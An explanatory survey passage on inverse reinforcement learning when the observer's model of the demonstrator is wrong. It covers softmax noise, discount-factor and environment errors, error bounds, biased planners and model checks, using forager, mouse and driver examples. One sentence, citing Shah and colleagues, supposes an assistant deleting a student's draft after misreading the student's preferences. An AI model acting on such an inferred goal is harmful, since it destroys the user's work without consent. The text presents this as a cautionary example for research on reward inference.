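| Softmax over optimal Q-values | Takes every action sometimes and, in every state, the best actions most often | Follows a softmax policy with any positive η |
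| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Follows a maximum causal entropy policy with any positive η |

Suppose a forager has three paths worth 1, 0.9 and 0. It takes the best path 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, however bad they are. An observer who assumes the forager follows a softmax policy with η = 1 correctly infers that the first path is best, but also infers that the other two are equally good. If the first path floods, the observer has no reason to choose the path worth 0.9 over the one worth nothing.

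Under the looser standard, softmax is arguably a safe default, because agents with many kinds of noise still choose the best actions most often. This condition fails for a forager that misremembers which path to take at a fork and usually takes the wrong one.

A wrong η is the mildest error, because only the product of η and the reward affects a softmax policy. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a demonstrator with a different η as one with a rescaled reward, and shows that the resulting shortfall is at most a constant times (true η / assumed η − 1)². This bound is about a hundredth of the constant when the assumed η is 10% too low or too high, and equals the constant when the assumed η is half the true one. These results apply when the observer knows the policy or can collect plenty of data. With ten visits, a wrong η still makes the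 observer far too confident or too cautious.

### Small errors in the discount factor or the environment

Skalse and Abate also proved that the observer needs the exact discount factor and transition probabilities to be sure of getting the optimal policies right. They presumed that a slightly wrong value would do only slight harm. Two years later, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that it can do more.

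The STARC distance measures the error between two reward functions. It is computed by removing the parts of each function that never affect how policies rank, rescaling the remainders to the same size, and halving the ordinary distance between them. Two rewards that rank policies identically are at distance 0, and two that rank them in opposite orders are at distance 1. Unrelated rewards are usually about 0.5 apart. The distance is small exactly when planning for one reward instead of the other can lose only a small share of the possible value.

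Any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward at least 0.5 away from the true reward, for some true rewards. Suppose a mouse can eat a crumb worth 0.5 now or go through a tunnel and reach cheese worth 1 one step later. If the mouse's discount factor γ is 0.9, the tunnel is worth 0.9. An observer who wrongly assumes γ = 0.89 can explain the mouse's choices with any rewards that make the tunnel worth 0.9 at that discount factor.

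| Reward for entering the tunnel | Reward at the far end | Value of the tunnel if γ = 0.89 | Value of the tunnel if γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.011 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 89.01 | −99 | 0.90 | −0.09 |

Both rows fit the behaviour equally well, but an observer who accepts the bottom row and later plans with the correct discount factor will eat the crumb, which is the option the mouse likes less. Adding γx to the reward now and subtracting x one step later leaves the value unchanged at the assumed discount factor γ. At a slightly different discount factor, it changes the value by the difference times x, and x can be as large as we like.

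In this example, an observer who keeps using γ = 0.89 in the same environment still chooses the tunnel, because the inferred reward reproduces the mouse's preferences there. A prior that restricts every reward to between −1 and 1 also helps, because the tunnel's value can then be wrong by at most 0.01. The mouse's behaviour is consistent with rewards of 89 and −99, so the prior has to rule them out.

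A wrong model of the environment causes similar errors. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid on which an agent that tries to go right ends up moving right, up and right, or down and right, each with probability one third. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each of the diagonals, which also averages 1. If both functions give each mirrored move to the left the negative of these rewards, they produce the same behaviour on the slippery grid. On a dry grid, where the agent always moves as intended, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

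They also prove that under any continuous model, including softmax, a tiny error in the policy can lead the observer to infer a very wrong reward. With η = 1, a forager with the reward (0.01, 0) goes left 50.25% of the time, and one with (0, 0.01) goes left 49.75% of the time. No record of ordinary length can distinguish them, yet the STARC distance between their rewards is the largest possible, because it measures losses relative to the largest loss possible. Confusing the two does little harm in absolute terms, since choosing the wrong path loses either forager only 0.01 per visit.

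Skalse and Abate (2024) collect these results in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and advise caution in using inverse reinforcement learning to learn people's preferences. The guarantees they study must hold for every possible reward, so one contrived counterexample is enough to break them. They expect that a prior, or a restriction on the possible rewards, could restore some of the guarantees, but have only preliminary results. The theorems don't establish how often a Bayesian observer with a sensible prior would go badly wrong. They also leave open whether similar results hold for hyperbolic discounters.

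### When the reward error stays bounded

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they too start with a bad case. Suppose a forager chooses a spot on a riverbank, numbered from 0 to 1. The better spots are near 0 if an unknown number θ, also between 0 and 1, is low, and near 1 if it is high. The observer sees the forager choose spot 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. But suppose foragers with θ close to 0 are irrationally drawn to a tiny stretch of bank around that spot. If the stretch is narrow enough, their overall policy is almost identical to the one the observer assumes, yet the θ inferred for them is at the wrong end of its range.

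Hong and colleagues prove that such a demonstrator exists for any record and any assumed model, provided that the actions are continuous. They consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice, because its bias must fall on exactly the actions that the observer happened to record. In the riverbank example, the forager would also hardly ever visit such a narrow stretch.

Their positive result is a bound on the average squared error in the inferred reward:

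average of (inferred reward − true reward)² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's real action probabilities and those that the observer's model predicts for the true reward. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. It measures how sharply the log probability of an action bends downwards as the reward changes. With unlimited data, the bound follows in four steps:

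1. Given the true reward, the model predicts the demonstrator's actions worse than the demonstrator's own policy does. The gap in average log probability is D.
2. No reward can make the model predict better than the demonstrator's own policy, so the best-fitting reward beats the true one by at most D.
3. By log-concavity, a reward at distance d from the best-fitting one predicts worse than it by at least (c/2) × d².
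4. The true reward's distance from the best-fitting one therefore satisfies d² ≤ 2D/c.

Suppose the left path is better by 1, so the softmax model with η = 1 predicts that the forager goes left 73% of the time, but it actually does so 70% of the time. Then D is 0.0024, and the observer infers a difference of 0.85, an error of 0.15. If the observer knows that the true difference is between 0 and 3, c is 0.045 and the bound on the error is 0.33. If differences of up to 10 are possible, c is about 0.00005 and the bound rises to about 10, which is too large to rule out any of them. A nearly perfect forager behaves almost identically whether its favourite path is better by 9 or by 10, so a small modelling error can change the inferred difference a lot.

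Log-concavity can also fail outright. In a navigation example on a 3 × 3 grid, going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so seeing the agent go up supports two separate ranges of θ. Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for leaving this assumption mostly unexamined, and for assuming that only one reward fits the data best. They also object to measuring error by the plain distance between rewards, which can be large for rewards that rank policies identically and tiny for rewards that rank them in opposite orders.

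For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues bound D by

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (difference in γ) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

where γ and γ′ are the true and assumed discount factors. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, this gives 3.6. That is very loose, since an observer who expects a coin toss and meets a mouse that always makes the same choice has a D of only 0.69. But the bound does shrink to zero as the discount factors converge, as long as rewards are limited in size.

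### Experiments with biased demonstrators

Hong and colleagues tested whether the error stays proportionate. Their first simulations used three grids of 8 × 4 squares, with lava, a waypoint worth 1 and a goal worth 3. Moves went astray 30% of the time. The observer assumed a softmax-like demonstrator and had to infer the value of the goal. The real demonstrators either underestimated how often moves go astray or discounted future rewards too heavily. In all three grids, the error in the inferred value grew at most in proportion to D.

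The same result held in a version of Lunar Lander where the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad. Some simulated pilots misjudged the engine's power, and others had not finished training. Each inference used 10,000 observations.

They also collected landings from ten people, who tended to crash early because they didn't allow properly for gravity, and trained a program to imitate them. The observer's model mixed a near-optimal pilot with this imitation in varying proportions. The error in the inferred position shrank as the proportion of imitation increased.

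This result is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the model was moving towards the policy that generated the data and so had to end up accurate. A researcher improving a model of people does not know their true policy and cannot move the model towards it in this way. The observer also had only one number to infer in every experiment, so rewards could not cancel out as they do in the tunnel example.

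The effects of some modelling errors fade as data accumulate. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) simulates a demonstrator that learns the values of four options over 2,000 rounds, and an observer that is wrong about how uncertain the demonstrator initially was about one of them. The observer's errors were largest early on and generally shrank, as one would expect, since the demonstrator's starting point matters less as it learns. The effects of a false assumption about a permanent habit don't fade in this way.

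### Mistakes that carry information

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021, *Human irrationality*) asked how well an observer could infer a demonstrator's reward if it knew exactly what mistakes the demonstrator makes. They created biased planners by changing one part of Bellman's equation at a time. For example, changing the transition probabilities gives a demonstrator that is too optimistic or overestimates its control over chance, and changing the discounting gives a short-sighted one.

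The experiment ran these planners on 20 random decision problems with ten states and two actions. Three of the states had unknown rewards with four possible values each, giving 64 possible reward functions. The observer saw 3, 15 or 30 steps and computed the exact posterior. The measure was log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the posterior probability of the true reward, so lower is better.

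At some strength, every bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses led to better inference than perfect planning. With 30 steps, the most informative demonstrator was optimistic, followed by one that underestimated its control over chance and one with softmax noise. Results were similar on a small grid.

An agent's mistakes help an observer infer its reward when their frequency depends on the reward. An optimal forager always goes left, whether the rewards for left and right are (1, 0), (2, 0) or (3, 0). A softmax forager with η = 1 goes left 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, respectively, so the observer can infer from its error rate how much better the left path is. This only works if the observer knows η.

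Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible rewards that differed in how much the driver valued speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in the same way under all four. Drivers who planned less far ahead and cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Typical probability of the true reward |
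|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.25 |

Before seeing any driving, the observer gave each reward a probability of 0.25, so it learned almost nothing from the driver who planned furthest ahead.

An observer who doesn't know about the bias can lose far more than it could have gained. When Chan and colleagues interpreted all the biased demonstrators with a softmax model, the inference was often worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. This can happen with the forager that misremembers the fork. If two rewards are equally likely at first, the observer's log loss starts at 0.69, so it can fall by at most 0.69. After ten visits, a softmax observer with η = 1 gives the true reward a probability of about 0.02, which raises its log loss to 4.0.

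In the random problems, that softmax observer used a fixed η of 10, which makes it very sure of its conclusions. An observer who inferred η would probably have lost less, but the experiments didn't include one. The experiments showed that the observer doesn't need a perfect model. Assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength was often much better than assuming softmax. So was confusing two types of short-sightedness, planning only a few steps ahead and discounting future rewards too heavily.

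### Whether to keep softmax as the default

These losses are the main argument for richer models. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also cite several studies in which modelling people's errors improved the inferred reward. The argument for softmax is that a richer model can explain the same behaviour in more ways, and that researchers may choose the wrong bias to model.

Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline. An observer who assumes softmax choice can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish late. One who assumes hyperbolic discounting may conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant acting on this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

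One attempt to learn the planner used a neural network whose layers imitate repeated use of Bellman's equation. The network was trained on grids where the rewards were known, then frozen. The guessed rewards on other grids were then adjusted until the network's output matched the demonstrator's behaviour.

Another version needed no known rewards and instead pushed the network towards optimal planning, which made it more robust to different kinds of demonstrator. Because the network planned poorly, an exact planner with a slightly wrong assumption about rationality did better than either version. This gives some support for softmax, but the result may reflect the neural networks of 2019 more than learning biases in general.

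Suppose that one forager in ten has its memory of the two paths swapped, and that η is 1. The observer initially considers the rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally likely, sees 100 visits, and then chooses a path on the forager's behalf.

| Chance of a swapped memory that the observer allows for | Average log loss | Foragers for which it chooses the right path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain softmax) | 4.6 | 90% |
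| 10% (the true share) | 0.33 | 90% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 50% |

Plain softmax does much worse than the prior on log loss, but leads to choices as good as those from the correct model. Allowing for the mistake makes the observer appropriately uncertain without changing its choice. This is useful if the observer can ask a question, look for more evidence or refuse to act when an error would be serious. Allowing too much for the mistake is worse than ignoring it, because the observer then learns nothing from the behaviour. A reasonable compromise is softmax with an unknown η and a small probability for each systematic mistake that the observer has independent reason to suspect.

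### Checking a model against the record

Bayesian statisticians often test a model with a posterior predictive check. Many times over, the observer draws a reward and a policy from the posterior and simulates a record as long as the real one. The observer then compares some feature of the real record with the same feature in the simulated ones.

Suppose a forager goes left on 45 of its first 50 visits and 25 of its next 50. A softmax model with a fixed policy fits the total of 70 lefts well, so checking only the total would reveal no problem. But fewer than one in 10,000 records simulated from that model would have a difference of 20 or more between the two halves, so the observer should reject the assumption that the forager's policy stays the same. This check doesn't show why the policy changed. The forager may have grown tired, learned something about the paths or begun to want different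 food.

A model can also fail a check because the record is incomplete. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a doctor may act on something nobody wrote down, so that a good decision looks like a poor one. They calculate the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal. If that change is small and medically plausible, missing information may be a better explanation than a careless doctor or an unusual goal.

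To compare models, the observer can compute the probability each one assigns to the record, averaged over that model's prior on rewards and errors. This average, called the marginal likelihood, penalises a flexible model for spreading its probability over many records that didn't occur. The results below are for the original ten visits, with seven lefts and three rights, and equal prior probabilities for (1, 0) and (0, 1).

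| Model of the forager | Probability of the record | Probability that it prefers left |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 0.00098 | 0.50 |
| Softmax, η = 5 | 0.0000001 | More than 0.9999 |
| Softmax, η = 1 | 0.00111 | 0.98 |
| Softmax, η = 1, with a 10% chance of swapped memory | 0.00111 | 0.89 |
| Softmax, Gamma(1, 1) prior on η | 0.00088 | 0.85 |
| The same, but as likely to avoid its goals as to pursue them | 0.00088 | 0.50 |

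The comparison rules out η = 5, but the record is too short to separate the other models by much. More visits would distinguish the random chooser from the other models. But neither more visits nor tests on held-out visits could separate the two rows with η = 1, or the two with the Gamma prior, because the models in each pair give every possible record the same probability, even though they imply different rewards for the forager. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the general point that a false decision model still implies a well-defined reward, but that reward need not be the agent's own.

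Predicting behaviour under changed conditions is a harder test. If the observer puts up a signpost at the fork, a forager that wants the left-hand food and remembers the paths correctly should keep going left. One that wants the right-hand food but remembers the paths the wrong way round should change sides, if it can read the sign and trusts it. The observer has to think of the mistake before designing such a test. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far an observer can predict an AI system's actions after its environment changes, when many internal models of the world fit its past behaviour. The observer may then be able to predict only a set of possible actions.
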